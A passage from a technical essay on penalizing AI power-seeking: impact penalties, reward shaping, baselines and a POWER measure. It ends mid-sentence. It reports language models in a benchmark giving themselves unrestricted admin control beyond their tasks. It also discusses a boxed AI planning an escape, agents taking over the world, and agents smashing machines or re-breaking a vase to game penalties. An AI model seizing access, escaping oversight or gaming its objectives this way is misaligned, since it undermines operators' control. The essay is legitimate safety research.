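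Under Turner's procedure for finding λ, the designers start with a very large value and lower it slowly until the agent does something reasonably helpful. He had shown elsewhere in the series that this avoids catastrophe if the penalty for every catastrophic plan is sufficiently larger than the penalty for the most drastic plan the designers would accept, for example ten times as large. The margin is much smaller in the workshops. Expanding by building eight machines brings a discounted penalty of 6.33λ under equation 5, only 8 percent more than the 5.85λ for fetching wire for ever.

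In *Low-impact agency*, a review of such penalties, Naiff and Goel (2023) raise the same difficulty for impact measures in general. Designers who lower the penalty step by step assume that the agent will change smoothly from safe and useless to harmful and effective, and that it will be both safe and useful somewhere in between. Naiff and Goel warn that this middle range may be hard to find or unstable, and that designers may not notice when they leave it, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designers do not.

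One reader of Turner's essay feared subtler failures. For example, an agent might sacrifice any chance of settling other galaxies to take complete control of our own, and the loss could hide the gain. Turner replied that this depended on whether there was a buffer between catastrophes and reasonable plans, which he thought likely. He was also encouraged by the history of AUP, in which people had repeatedly announced fatal problems that later turned out to be matters of design. The reader thought the same history pointed to more problems and more patches. Equation 5 partly supports the reader, because the divisor Turner added to keep the penalty from vanishing also gives a machine and a piece of wire the same penalty.

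### Tests since 2020

Krakovna proposed an experiment that would have settled part of the dispute. In its environment, an agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. The own-goal penalty would have to make the agent choose the first behaviour at some value of λ, rather than only switch it between taking over the world and doing nothing as λ changed. The strawberry comes from a problem posed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Naiff and Goel also discuss. In that problem, an AI has to put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate, and do nothing else.

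She made the proposal after a more general call for tests in a variety of environments. Turner had replied to that call that he was curious, and suggested that a newcomer to the field could program a power-seeking grid devised by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher. By January 2021, in the exchange about an AI reaching for wire, Turner had largely given up on the formula. He now thought that penalizing an agent for gaining ability at its own goal was worse than penalizing its average gain across many goals. He wrote that there might still be a good way to do the former, but "Equation 5 isn't it".

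Nobody appears to have run Krakovna's test on an own-goal penalty since. The closest experiment is in Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He generated 20 random goals, averaged the agent's gain in Q* over waiting across them, and subtracted that average, multiplied by a λ of 0.01, from the agent's reward. Unlike ordinary AUP, this penalty had no absolute value, so a fall in average ability gave the agent a small bonus. In episodes of 20 steps, the agent behaved exactly as it did under ordinary AUP. The experiment shows that a penalty on gains alone can match the older one in a small setting, but it did not test whether an agent can do its job when it is penalized for every improvement in its ability to reach its own goal.

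*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) is a recent benchmark that resembles the strawberry test but uses no penalty. It gave seven language models the job of running a Linux computer and checked whether they took more power than their tasks required. One task was to create a user account that could only read the system's logs. A model that created the account but also gave itself unrestricted, password-free control of the machine would fail. Over 2,800 tasks, after correction for errors by the AI judge, the rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of Gemini's rate came from confusion, since the model tended to start later tasks before they were assigned.

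Azarm and colleagues drew the line at what the task needs, unlike any of Turner's equations. By their standard, an agent told to make one clip could fetch the wire freely but could not justify a second machine. This standard was hard to apply. The AI judge at first flagged too many harmless extras as power-seeking, so the researchers revised its instructions, eventually telling it to overlook unneeded use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. Human reviewers still rejected 11 of the 51 cases it flagged.

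## Moving reward in time without changing behaviour

Shah's argument and Turner's formulas both rely on separating an act's immediate reward from the later reward it makes possible. A theorem from 1999 shows that a designer can move reward between the two without changing which behaviour is best. The theorem came from a practical problem in training, where extra rewards can help an agent learn faster but careless ones change what it learns to do. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a case in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

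### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that cannot have this effect. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For each step from s to s′, the agent then receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. By the theorem, the same policies are optimal before and after the change, whatever potentials the designer picks.

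To prove it, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. γ²Φ(s₂) and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. If the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

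The same sum shows that V*(s) becomes V*(s) − Φ(s) and Q*(s,a) becomes Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). The advantage of an act over doing nothing is the difference between two Q* values in the same state, so Φ(s) cancels and the advantage is unchanged, but its two parts change. If the act leads to s′ and doing nothing leads to s″, the difference in immediate reward rises by γ[Φ(s′) − Φ(s″)], and the discounted difference in later ability falls by the same amount.

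Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer knows nothing about how the environment works, shaping is the only added reward guaranteed to preserve the best policies, apart from one that just changes the unit of reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that this still holds when the designer knows that many transitions are impossible, as long as the agent might be able to choose between any two possible next states.

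### The workshops with their rewards moved

In Workshop B, having wire is worth 0.526 more than not having it. Suppose the designer sets Φ at 0.526 for the state with wire and at 0 for the state without. Fetching then earns 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474, and bending earns 1 − 0.526 = 0.474.

| State | Action | Reward before | Reward after | Q* before | Q* after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| no wire | fetch | 0 | 0.474 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
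| no wire | wait | 0 | 0 | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| wire | bend | 1 | 0.474 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| wire | wait | 0 | −0.053 | 4.74 | 4.21 |

Both states are now worth 4.74, so fetching no longer counts as a gain in ability. Fetching still beats waiting by 0.474, but all of that advantage now comes as immediate reward. An agent under Shah's reading of the instruction could fetch and bend forever, and even a greedy agent would work at full speed.

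The method behind this apparent repair also removes the ban on machines. Let Φ(s) be V*(s). (In Workshop A these potentials have no upper limit, but capacity rises by at most one machine per step, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) still goes to zero.) The new V* is zero in every state, and each action's reward is the amount by which it falls short of the best action. With one machine, building earns 0, making a clip earns −2.87 and waiting earns −3.87. Building no longer raises V*, so it shows no gain in ability. An agent that always took the highest immediate reward would now build all eight extra machines.

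*MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers* (Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2024) calls such a problem "normal" and uses the idea to find best policies without calculating values. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) proves that each family of rewards related by shaping contains exactly one normal member, and that each reward function corresponds to a unique pair of normal form and V*. The normal form determines which actions are best, and V* can be any function of the state. So for any numbers chosen as the agent's "ability" in each state, some reward produces those numbers and keeps the same best behaviour.

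For some learning agents, it also makes no difference whether the same number is entered as reward or as expected future value. Wiewiora (2011) proved that an agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials included in its estimates of Q*. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against extending this result to every learning rule, particularly to neural networks and other nonlinear approximations.

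### A penalty that cancels itself

The theorem also undermines what looks like the most natural penalty on gaining ability. Since the agent discounts the future, a designer might compare its ability before an act with its discounted ability afterwards and subtract

λ[γV*(s′) − V*(s)].

This is shaping with Φ = −λV*, so no value of λ can change the best policy. In Workshop A, the penalty for building the first machine is 0.9 × 43.05 − 38.74 = 0. Making a clip with one machine, or waiting, has a penalty of −3.87λ, which is a bonus. Increasing λ from 0 to 100 raises the value of never building from 10 to 3,884 and the value of the best plan from 38.74 to 3,913, so the gap between them stays at 28.74.

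Leaving out γ gives a penalty that does have an effect:

λ[V*(s′) − V*(s)] = λ[γV*(s′) − V*(s)] + λ(1 − γ)V*(s′).

The first term on the right is the shaping term again, so it drops out. This leaves only the tax on good states that Shah derived for constant scaling. That tax exists only because the penalty omits a delay that the agent's goal accounts for.

Unlike the penalties on gains alone, this one gives reward back for losses, which makes it surprisingly good at separating wire from machines. Fetching wire incurs a penalty of 0.526λ, but bending it one step later returns the same amount, discounted to 0.474λ at the time of the fetch. The net penalty per clip is only 0.053λ, so the agent keeps working until λ reaches 17.1. A machine is never used up, so its penalty is never returned, and the agent stops building altogether at λ = 1.86. Between these two values, the agent keeps one machine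 in Workshop A and goes on fetching wire in Workshop B, as the manager wanted.

If the agent could smash its only machine, doing so would lower V* from 38.74 to 34.87 and earn it a refund of 3.87λ. Once λ exceeds 2.58, that is more than the 10 it could earn by making clips forever, so most of the useful range of λ disappears. The result also depends on when the reward arrives. If the designer had first put the reward into normal form, V* and the penalty would both be zero everywhere, and the agent would build all eight machines at any λ.

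### Goals that pay only at the end

A designer can also move reward the other way, until almost all work counts as gaining ability. Suppose Workshop A runs for a month of ten steps and the agent makes one clip in each. The owner could give a reward of 1 per clip as before, or could credit each clip to an account, add interest of 11 percent per step to offset the discounting, and give the balance as reward at the last step. The final reward would be 16.81, worth 6.51 at the start of the month, the same as ten separate rewards of 1. This is also shaping, with each state's potential equal to minus the balance, as long as the state records the balance and the time left. The owner has to give the whole balance at the end because, in tasks that end, the potential must be zero in the final state, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026)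 repeats from earlier work.

Under the new arrangement, making a clip in the first step earns no immediate reward but raises V* by 1.11 compared with waiting. It therefore counts as a gain in ability, as does every other clip before the last. An agent following Shah's reading of the ban would sit idle for nine steps and make one clip in the tenth, whereas it would make ten clips if it were rewarded for each one.

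Many goals, such as winning a game or proving a theorem, already have this form, and the steps before the end count as use only if someone decides to credit them earlier. *TACO* (2026), a method for training AI agents that use tools, gives such credit. It starts with a reward for the final outcome, probes the agent's state before and after a step, scores both probes by the standard used for the outcome, and adds the difference to the reward. This has the form of shaping with γ = 1, but the probes only approximate the value of a state, so the theorem's guarantee does not fully apply.

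### Anchoring reward in finished clips

A defender of the line can reply that these alternatives are accounting tricks. A clip is a real object that someone can count and sell, and a piece of wire in the agent's hand is not a fraction of a clip. Reward should therefore arrive only when a clip is finished, much as economists treat consumption as an observable event. This rule is reasonable and would settle the matter in both workshops.

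The agent's behaviour does not reveal whether a reward follows the rule, however. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, cite a proof that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, a change of unit, or a reallocation of reward among an action's possible results that leaves its average unchanged. Even a complete ranking of policies therefore does not determine when the reward arrives. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that similar shifts exist for agents that do not discount exponentially, at least in tasks that end.

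Other kinds of evidence can determine when reward arrives. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the total reward for every complete course of events determines the reward function only up to shaping. Comparisons between fragments of a course of events reveal much more, because one can compare a fragment containing a single fetch with an empty one. Under the original reward in Workshop B the two are equal, while under the shaped reward the fetch is better by 0.474. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible step if people's choices are noisy in a particular way, with errors becoming less frequent as the difference grows.

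To answer such a question, though, a person has to judge a fetch while ignoring what the wire is for. Someone who prefers the fragment that ends with wire in hand may be thinking ahead to its use. Comparing starting points avoids this difficulty. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that shaping is guaranteed to preserve preferences only between courses of events that start from the same states or the same mixture of states. An owner could therefore say how many clips starting the month with wire would be worth, and the answer that fits a reward per clip would be 0.53.

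Designers who write the reward themselves don't need to ask, but they do have to keep training aids separate from the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* describes potentials that keep improving during training. The best policy stays the same throughout, but if a designer calculated V* from the shaped reward, a ban on raising V* would forbid different acts as the potentials changed.

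Anchoring thus gives the line a definite position, but it is the one that forbids fetching wire.

### Canonical rewards

Instead of relying on real events, one could pick a standard member of each family of equivalent rewards and draw the line there. Researchers have proposed several such canonical forms, mainly to compare reward functions without being misled by shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use

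C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random. In effect, the potential of a state is the average reward for a random action there, and the last term only shifts every reward by the same amount. If two rewards differ by shaping, the formula turns them into the same canonical reward.

The user chooses the probabilities for the random draws, which Gleave and colleagues call "arbitrary". To apply the formula to Workshop B, suppose the agent can attempt all three actions in either state, and bending without wire or fetching with wire achieves nothing. If each action has a probability of one third, the potential of having wire is 0.333, and fetching raises V* by 0.526 − 0.333 = 0.19. If bending has a probability of 0.6, fetching lowers V* by 0.07. Equal probabilities aren't neutral either. If the designer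 listed whistling as a second way of doing nothing, the probability of bending would drop to a quarter and fetching would raise V* by 0.28.

Jenner and colleagues chose a different representative, the divergence-free reward, which has the smallest weighted sum of squares of all equivalent rewards. It therefore spreads reward as evenly as the weights allow. With equal weights for all possible transitions in Workshop B, fetching gives a reward of 0.249 and bending 0.251, and a fetch raises V* by only 0.001. In a version of Workshop A with room for nine machines, building the first extra one still raises V* by 2.35. Removing that gain would require large penalties for waiting and other inferior actions, which would increase the sum of squares.

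This comes close to the manager's line, though nobody designed it for that purpose. But the result depends on the weights. Doubling the weight on waiting without wire turns the tiny gain from fetching into a loss of 0.003. More seriously, if nearly all the weight goes to the steps that the best plan takes, the result approaches the normal form and the gain from building disappears too. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the weights. They add that equal weights don't solve this when states vary continuously, because what counts as equal depends on the units and coordinates used to describe the states.

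The method in *STARC* can use the value of following any policy as the potential, which shows how wide the choice is. A policy of waiting forever has zero value in either workshop, so using it leaves the reward per clip unchanged. Using the best policy gives the normal form. If the policy uses whatever is at hand but never fetches or builds, then fetching and building both count as losses, because V* now measures how much the agent could still improve on that policy, and each act reduces the improvement that remains.

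| Form of the reward | Change in V* from fetching wire (B) | Change in V* from building the first machine (A) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward per finished clip | 0.53 | 4.30 |
| Random-action form, all three actions equally likely | 0.19 | 3.97 |
| Random-action form, bending or making 60% likely | −0.07 | 3.70 |
| Divergence-free form, equal weights | 0.001 | 2.35 |
| Value of a policy that never fetches or builds | −0.47 | −5.70 |
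| Normal form | 0 | 0 |

These choices matter much less for comparing rewards, because Skalse and colleagues proved in *STARC* that all the distance measures they define agree up to constant factors, whichever canonical form they start from. A constant factor cannot make a distance negative, but a different canonical form can turn a gain in ability into a loss. The normal form is the only one in the table that needs neither weights nor a rule about when reward arrives, and under it no act in any environment can raise V*.

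## What an ideal planner can already do

A designer can make a gain in ability disappear from V* by moving reward in time. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, raised a doubt that applies even if the reward stays where it is. When Turner gave a short talk about power in June 2020, Miles asked him how an agent's power could ever change. Miles said that if an agent in a box can already think of a good plan for getting out, there is a sense in which it already has the power it seems to gain by escaping. He wanted to know how Turner separated current power from potential future power.

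Turner (TurnTrout in the transcript) called this "the big issue" with measuring power by optimal value. He replied that an agent with consistent beliefs about the future does not expect its power to grow, because of conservation of expected evidence. If the agent expected new evidence to raise its estimate on average, the estimate should already be higher. On this view, an agent sees itself gaining power only when events surprise it. For example, an agent that thought escape was too hard would consider itself far more powerful if somebody let it out.

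Suppose an agent can get 10 inside the box and 100 outside, ignoring any delay. If its escape plan works nine times in ten and failure leaves it where it was, its prospects before the attempt are worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91. Success raises them by 9 and failure lowers them by 81, so the average change is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 81 = 0. A second agent has no plan and sees a 1 percent chance that a guard will open the door. Its prospects are worth 10.9, and they rise by 89.1 if the guard opens it. When both agents escape, the planner's gain is about a tenth of the other's, and it would be zero if the plan could not fail. A penalty on surprising gains would therefore penalize lucky agents far more than competent ones.

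### Expected gains and rising values

The formal version of Turner's reply comes from the identity for Q*. When a is the best act in state s,

V*(s) = R(s,a) + γE[V*(s′)].

For any worse act, the right-hand side is smaller than V*(s). Now add up what the agent has collected so far and what it can still get, with both discounted to the start. After n steps the total is

W = R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿV*(sₙ).

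The next step replaces V*(sₙ) with Rₙ₊₁ + γV*(sₙ₊₁). If the agent acts optimally, the two are equal on average, so it expects W to stay the same. If it acts suboptimally, it should expect W to fall, and no action can make it expect W to rise.

In Workshop A, however, V* rises from 38.74 to 43.05 when the agent builds its first extra machine, and keeps rising until there are nine. The agent foresees all of this. The table shows what happens as the agent follows its best plan.

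| Steps taken | Capacity | V* at that point | V* discounted to the start | Clips so far, discounted | W |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 38.74 | 38.74 | 0 | 38.74 |
| 1 | 2 | 43.05 | 38.74 | 0 | 38.74 |
| 4 | 5 | 59.05 | 38.74 | 0 | 38.74 |
| 8 | 9 | 90.00 | 38.74 | 0 | 38.74 |
| 9 | 9 | 90.00 | 34.87 | 3.87 | 38.74 |
| 10 | 9 | 90.00 | 31.38 | 7.36 | 38.74 |

The two statements are compatible because V* always looks forward from the present, and the present moves. Having two machines is worth 43.05 at the moment the agent has them, and 0.9 × 43.05 = 38.74 one step earlier. A savings certificate behaves in the same way. It is worth more every year, but its owner is never richer than the terms of the certificate promised. Where each act leads to one known state, rearranging the identity gives

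V*(s′) − V*(s) = (1 − γ)V*(s′) − R(s,a).

The first term on the right is like interest, and the second is like a withdrawal. For the first extra machine, the interest is 0.1 × 43.05 = 4.30 and the agent withdraws nothing. With nine machines, the interest is 9 and the agent withdraws all of it as clips, so V* does not change.

Shah raised Miles's difficulty against Turner's whole series of essays. He argued that if gaining power means a change in what an agent believes it can get, then a perfect planner in a world without chance never gains any, because its beliefs never change as it carries out its plan. Turner agreed and extended the point to worlds with chance. He wrote that the agent "always had" the power and that people merely realize it. This made him more pessimistic about finding a clean formal version of "don't gain power". The argument is sound for W. V* does change along a perfect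 plan, which is why equation 5 could penalize the first machine, but it changes just as predictably when the agent fetches wire.

Turner's remark about people realizing it partly explains why we ordinarily feel that an agent has gained power. In notes to *The Gears of Impact* (2019), he linked how strongly an event affects someone to the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between what they expected before a step and what they expect after it, including any reward received during the step. For example, suppose an owner expects one clip per step forever, which is worth 10. The agent then builds a machine, and the owner now expects two clips per step from the next step on, which is worth 18. The owner's temporal-difference error is 8, and the agent's is zero.

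### Choosing only narrows the options

A second argument leads to Miles's conclusion without using a reward. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents an agent's situation as a tree in which each branching point is settled either by the agent's choice or by chance. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every point where it chooses, which gives each final outcome a probability. The agent's options are the sets of probabilities its strategies can produce.

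Suppose the agent takes one branch at a choice point. Any strategy it can follow from there was already part of a strategy it could have adopted before choosing, namely "take this branch, then go on like that". So choosing a branch can't expand what the agent can bring about, and usually narrows it.

In a ten-step month in Workshop A, where outcomes are described by the total number of clips, an agent with one machine can make up to 30. If it builds in the first step, it can still make 30, but it can no longer end the month with exactly one clip, since two machines make at least two whenever they run. If it makes a clip first instead, it rules out a total of zero and everything above 26. Building therefore adds no new reachable totals, but it keeps those above 26 reachable.

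Chance can widen an agent's options. Before the guard decides, no strategy gives the agent without a plan more than a 1 percent chance of being outside, but once the door is open, the agent can be outside for certain. New information can also widen the options. Tarsney shows that accepting free information never leaves an agent with fewer options than declining it. But the choice to look was in the tree from the beginning, so the options widen only when the agent learns the answer.

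If expanding a capability means adding to one's options by one's own choice, nobody ever does it, and a ban on it would forbid nothing. This is consistent with Turner's 2018 description of acts that enlarge the set of attainable outcomes, because he was comparing those acts with doing nothing. An agent that builds can reach more clips than if it had waited, but none that it couldn't already reach before building.

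### Gains compared with what?

Krakovna made a similar reply to Shah. She argued that the odd result, in which a perfect planner never gains anything, comes from comparing each state with the previous one and disappears when we compare acting with not acting. There are at least four possible baselines: the previous state, doing nothing for this step, the best other available act, and the agent's starting position. The table gives the difference in V* under each.

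| Act | Previous state | Doing nothing | Best other act | Starting position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: make, with one machine | 0 | 0 | −4.30 | 0 |
| A: build the first extra machine | 4.30 | 4.30 | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| A: make, after building one machine | 0 | 0 | −4.78 | 4.30 |
| A: make, while a neighbour unexpectedly delivers a machine | 4.30 | 0 | −4.78 | 4.30 |
| A: oil a machine that is about to fail | 3.87 | 3.87 | 0 | 0 |
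| B: fetch, having started without wire | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| B: fetch, having started with wire | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

In the row for oiling, the machine was sound at the start and the fault came as a surprise. Learning of the fault lowers the planner's V* to 34.87, so preventing the breakdown then counts as a gain even over the previous moment. The best alternative is to build a replacement while the old machine breaks, which leaves the workshop just as able.

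All four comparisons count the first extra machine as a gain, and they count the wire as one too if the agent started without it. If the agent begins the month with wire, only the comparison with the starting position distinguishes the machine from the wire. But that comparison also penalizes the agent for a machine the neighbour gives it, at every step while the machine stands there, which gives the agent a reason to smash it.

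*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) includes a small test of this kind of interference. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person while the agent has to reach a goal square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt. One remedy is to penalize departures from what the world would have become if the agent had never acted. In Workshop A, this removes the penalty for the neighbour's machine, which would have arrived anyway, but doesn't change how building and fetching are classed. It also creates the opposite fault. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

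Comparing each act with doing nothing for that step removes both incentives. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner tested the baselines on five small grid problems, and only the agent that made this stepwise comparison passed all five. He also explained what each baseline assumes. Comparing with the starting state assumes that somebody has already arranged the world well. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted assumes that the processes under way at the start will keep it in good order. The stepwise comparison assumes that those processes, including other people, keep adjusting to what the agent does. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the stepwise comparison for these reasons.

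But doing nothing isn't always neutral. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that an agent that does nothing while driving on a motorway will probably crash. By this measure, a driver who stays in lane makes an enormous gain in ability every second. Shah used the same case against Krakovna, who suggested comparing the driver with one who never left the garage. Shah answered that the roads would then be permanently empty, so all ordinary traffic would count as a huge impact on everyone. He preferred to compare what people do with what others expected them to do. Krakovna objected that expectations are hard to elicit and that a person may not have a single definite one.

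She also thought that the right comparison depends on the question. If one passenger steps on her foot on a crowded bus and another steals her wallet, comparing her situation with how it was before shows how much worse off she is in total, while comparing it with what would have happened if one of them had done nothing shows what that passenger did to her. This is a reason for a rule about an agent's own acts to use doing nothing as the baseline rather than the previous state, and the example of the neighbour's machine in the table is another.

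A stepwise comparison also misses delayed effects, so Krakovna and colleagues let both branches run on with the agent idle before comparing them. This does not help with the wire, because an idle agent still has both the wire and the machine any number of steps later. If, during those extra steps, the agent could use what it had, the comparison would distinguish the wire from the machine, since only the wire gets used up. But a designer would then have to say which acts count as using, and the baseline was supposed to supply that distinction.

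Lindner and colleagues found a related problem with agents undoing what they have done. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, but the agent with the vase should not put it back. They traced the difference to whether the agent is undoing a step towards the task or a result of the task. None of the baselines they examined captured this distinction, and they considered the problem unsolved.

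An act can also be compared with other acts, which requires no no-op or starting point. Turner and colleagues "consider power-seeking to be relative" and define one act as seeking more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. With V* in place of POWER, building counts as seeking more than making, and fetching as seeking more than waiting. But the verdict depends on which other acts are available. If a dealer offered the workshop ten machines at once, building a single one would count as seeking less than accepting the offer.

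### Older distinctions between kinds of ability

Philosophers distinguished having an ability from being able to acquire it long before anyone modelled planning agents. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle says people call someone "a knower" in two senses. Any human is a potential knower, because humans are capable of having knowledge. Someone who has learned grammar is a potential knower in a different sense, because they can use their knowledge at will if nothing outside prevents it. Actually using it is a further stage. According to *Potentiality in Aristotle’s Psychology and Ethics*, Aristotle's early work distinguished only between possessing knowledge and using it, and *On the Soul* added the potential to acquire it.

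This is close to the manager's line. Moving from the first stage to the second expands a capability, and moving from the second to the third exercises one. Miles's boxed agent resembles a gagged grammarian who has a plan for removing the gag. The agent already has the skill, but something outside it prevents it from using that skill.

Philosophers now describe such cases by distinguishing general from specific abilities. A pianist on a train keeps the general ability to play but lacks the specific ability, because there is no piano. Likewise, an agent without wire has the general ability to bend clips, and fetching wire gives it the specific ability to bend one now. This supports the view that fetching wire expands nothing important. The same reasoning applies to acquiring a second machine if the agent already knows how to run two. Both acts then supply a missing opportunity and leave the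 agent's skill unchanged. The distinction would separate the two acts only if the machine counted as part of the agent.

V* mixes skill and opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "power" as the general term for the possibilities inherent in things and agents. It treats abilities as one kind of power and affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer, as another. A factory owner who forbids new machines but welcomes a more skilful worker is limiting affordances but not abilities, yet either change would raise V*.

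Another approach is to consider what would happen if the agent tried. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, examine the view that someone is able to do something if they are disposed to do it when they try. They find that it shares some of the problems of an older analysis, on which being able to do something means that one would do it if one tried. The account needs a limit on how long the attempt may take. If trying to act outside the box may include carrying out the escape plan, the boxed agent would succeed and is therefore already able to do it, but if trying has to be something it can do at once, it would fail.

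### Putting a date on an ability

Stating that time limit answers Miles's question as he put it. At noon, an agent may be able to get outside by midnight but unable to do anything outside within the next minute. Escaping exercises the first ability and gives the agent the second. The time limit also settles the argument about options. An agent's choices can only narrow what it can bring about by a fixed date, but they can widen what it can do within a set time from the present, such as the next minute.

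Krakovna and colleagues built both readings into their measure of how reachable one state is from another. Without discounting, reachability is the probability of ever getting from the first state to the second. In Workshop A, the state with nine machines has a reachability of 1 before the agent builds anything, so building the first extra machine cannot raise it. With a discount of 0.9 per step, building that machine raises the reachability from 0.43 to 0.48, because the agent can then get to nine machines sooner.

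One can apply the idea directly to clips by asking how many the agent could make within a fixed number of steps, starting now.

| Steps allowed | A: one machine | A: two machines | B: without wire | B: with wire |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 30 | 36 | 5 | 5 |

With two steps allowed, building raises the maximum number of clips the agent could make from two to four, while fetching leaves it at one. The pattern is the same with ten steps. This is the first measure here that draws the manager's line without adjusting the reward or relying on a lucky starting position. It fails with one or three steps, because starting with wire then lets the agent make one more clip. Even numbers work because each clip takes two steps, so a designer who picks them is relying on knowledge of how the work is done. For a goal such as curing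 cancer, nobody knows how long a full cycle of work takes.

Choosing a date also doesn't settle how far ahead to look when judging what the agent can already do. If the limit is an hour, an agent with a fifty-minute escape plan already counts as able to act outside. An agent with a seventy-minute plan counts as unable at first, then gains the ability a little over ten minutes into its escape, while it is still in the box.

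## Measuring ability across many goals

A time limit specifies when an agent must be able to do something, but not what the ability is for. Fetching wire and building a machine both let the agent make more clips, so a measure based on clips alone has trouble distinguishing them, but they might differ in how much they help with other goals. One proposal is that an act expands a capability if it leaves the agent better able to reach many different goals. An act only exercises a capability if it serves the agent's own goal and leaves its ability to reach other goals unchanged or reduced. Bending wire into a clip would count as exercise, because the agent can't then bend the same piece into a hook. Earning money seems to count as expansion, since money is useful for almost anything.

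To test the proposal, suppose that people might want ten kinds of product, clips and nine others, and that each finished item gives a reward of 1 to an agent whose goal is that product. Wire can be made into any of the ten. One type of machine makes only clips, and another makes all ten products equally well. In a separate case, the agent's goal is to earn coins by selling clips. Coins don't help it earn more coins, but one coin would immediately buy an item of any of the nine other kinds. The table compares V* after each act with V* after waiting, first for the agent's own goal and then on average over that goal and the nine others.

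| Act | Rise in V* for the agent's own goal | Average rise over ten goals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fetch wire | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Build a machine that makes only clips | 4.30 | 0.43 |
| Build a machine that makes all ten products | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| Earn a coin | 0 | 0.90 |

The measure correctly singles out the all-purpose machine. But it now counts fetching wire as a larger expansion than building a clip machine, although the factory manager would forbid the machine and expect the agent to fetch the wire. Adding more goals that have no use for clips brings the clip machine's average closer to zero, so an agent could fill a continent with these machines and its measured ability would barely increase.

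The coin causes the opposite problem. Taking money is a shop's ordinary work, and a sale doesn't change the agent's ability to earn coins. But when ability is averaged over ten goals, each sale counts as a bigger expansion than a trip for wire. A rule against increasing one's ability to reach many goals would therefore make it hard to run a shop.

### POWER

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues replaced the list of goals with a probability distribution over reward functions. Each of these gives a reward R(s) for being in state s. Their measure is

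POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over the goals in the distribution, with V* worked out separately for each goal.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward just for being in its current state. The agent has no control over it, so it isn't part of the agent's ability to shape the future. The factor in front adjusts for scale. V* is a total over all future steps and usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so multiplying by 1 − γ turns it into something like an average per step. Dividing by γ makes up for the one-step delay before the first remaining reward.

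Their example compares three states. In the first, the agent is switched off and stays off. In the second, it can stay where it is or step next door, but if it steps next door it has to come straight back. In the third, it can move next door and can stay in either place. For each goal, every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

An agent that is switched off gets an average reward of 1/2 at every step. With γ = 0.9, its V* averages 5. Subtracting the current step's reward of 0.5 leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a POWER of 0.5.

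In the third state, the agent can move to the better of two places and stay there. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so the state's POWER is 2/3 for any discount factor.

The second state falls between the two. At the next step, the agent can again have the better of two rewards, worth 2/3 on average. One step later, it is in its original place whichever it chose, and the reward there averages 1/2. The pattern then repeats, which gives

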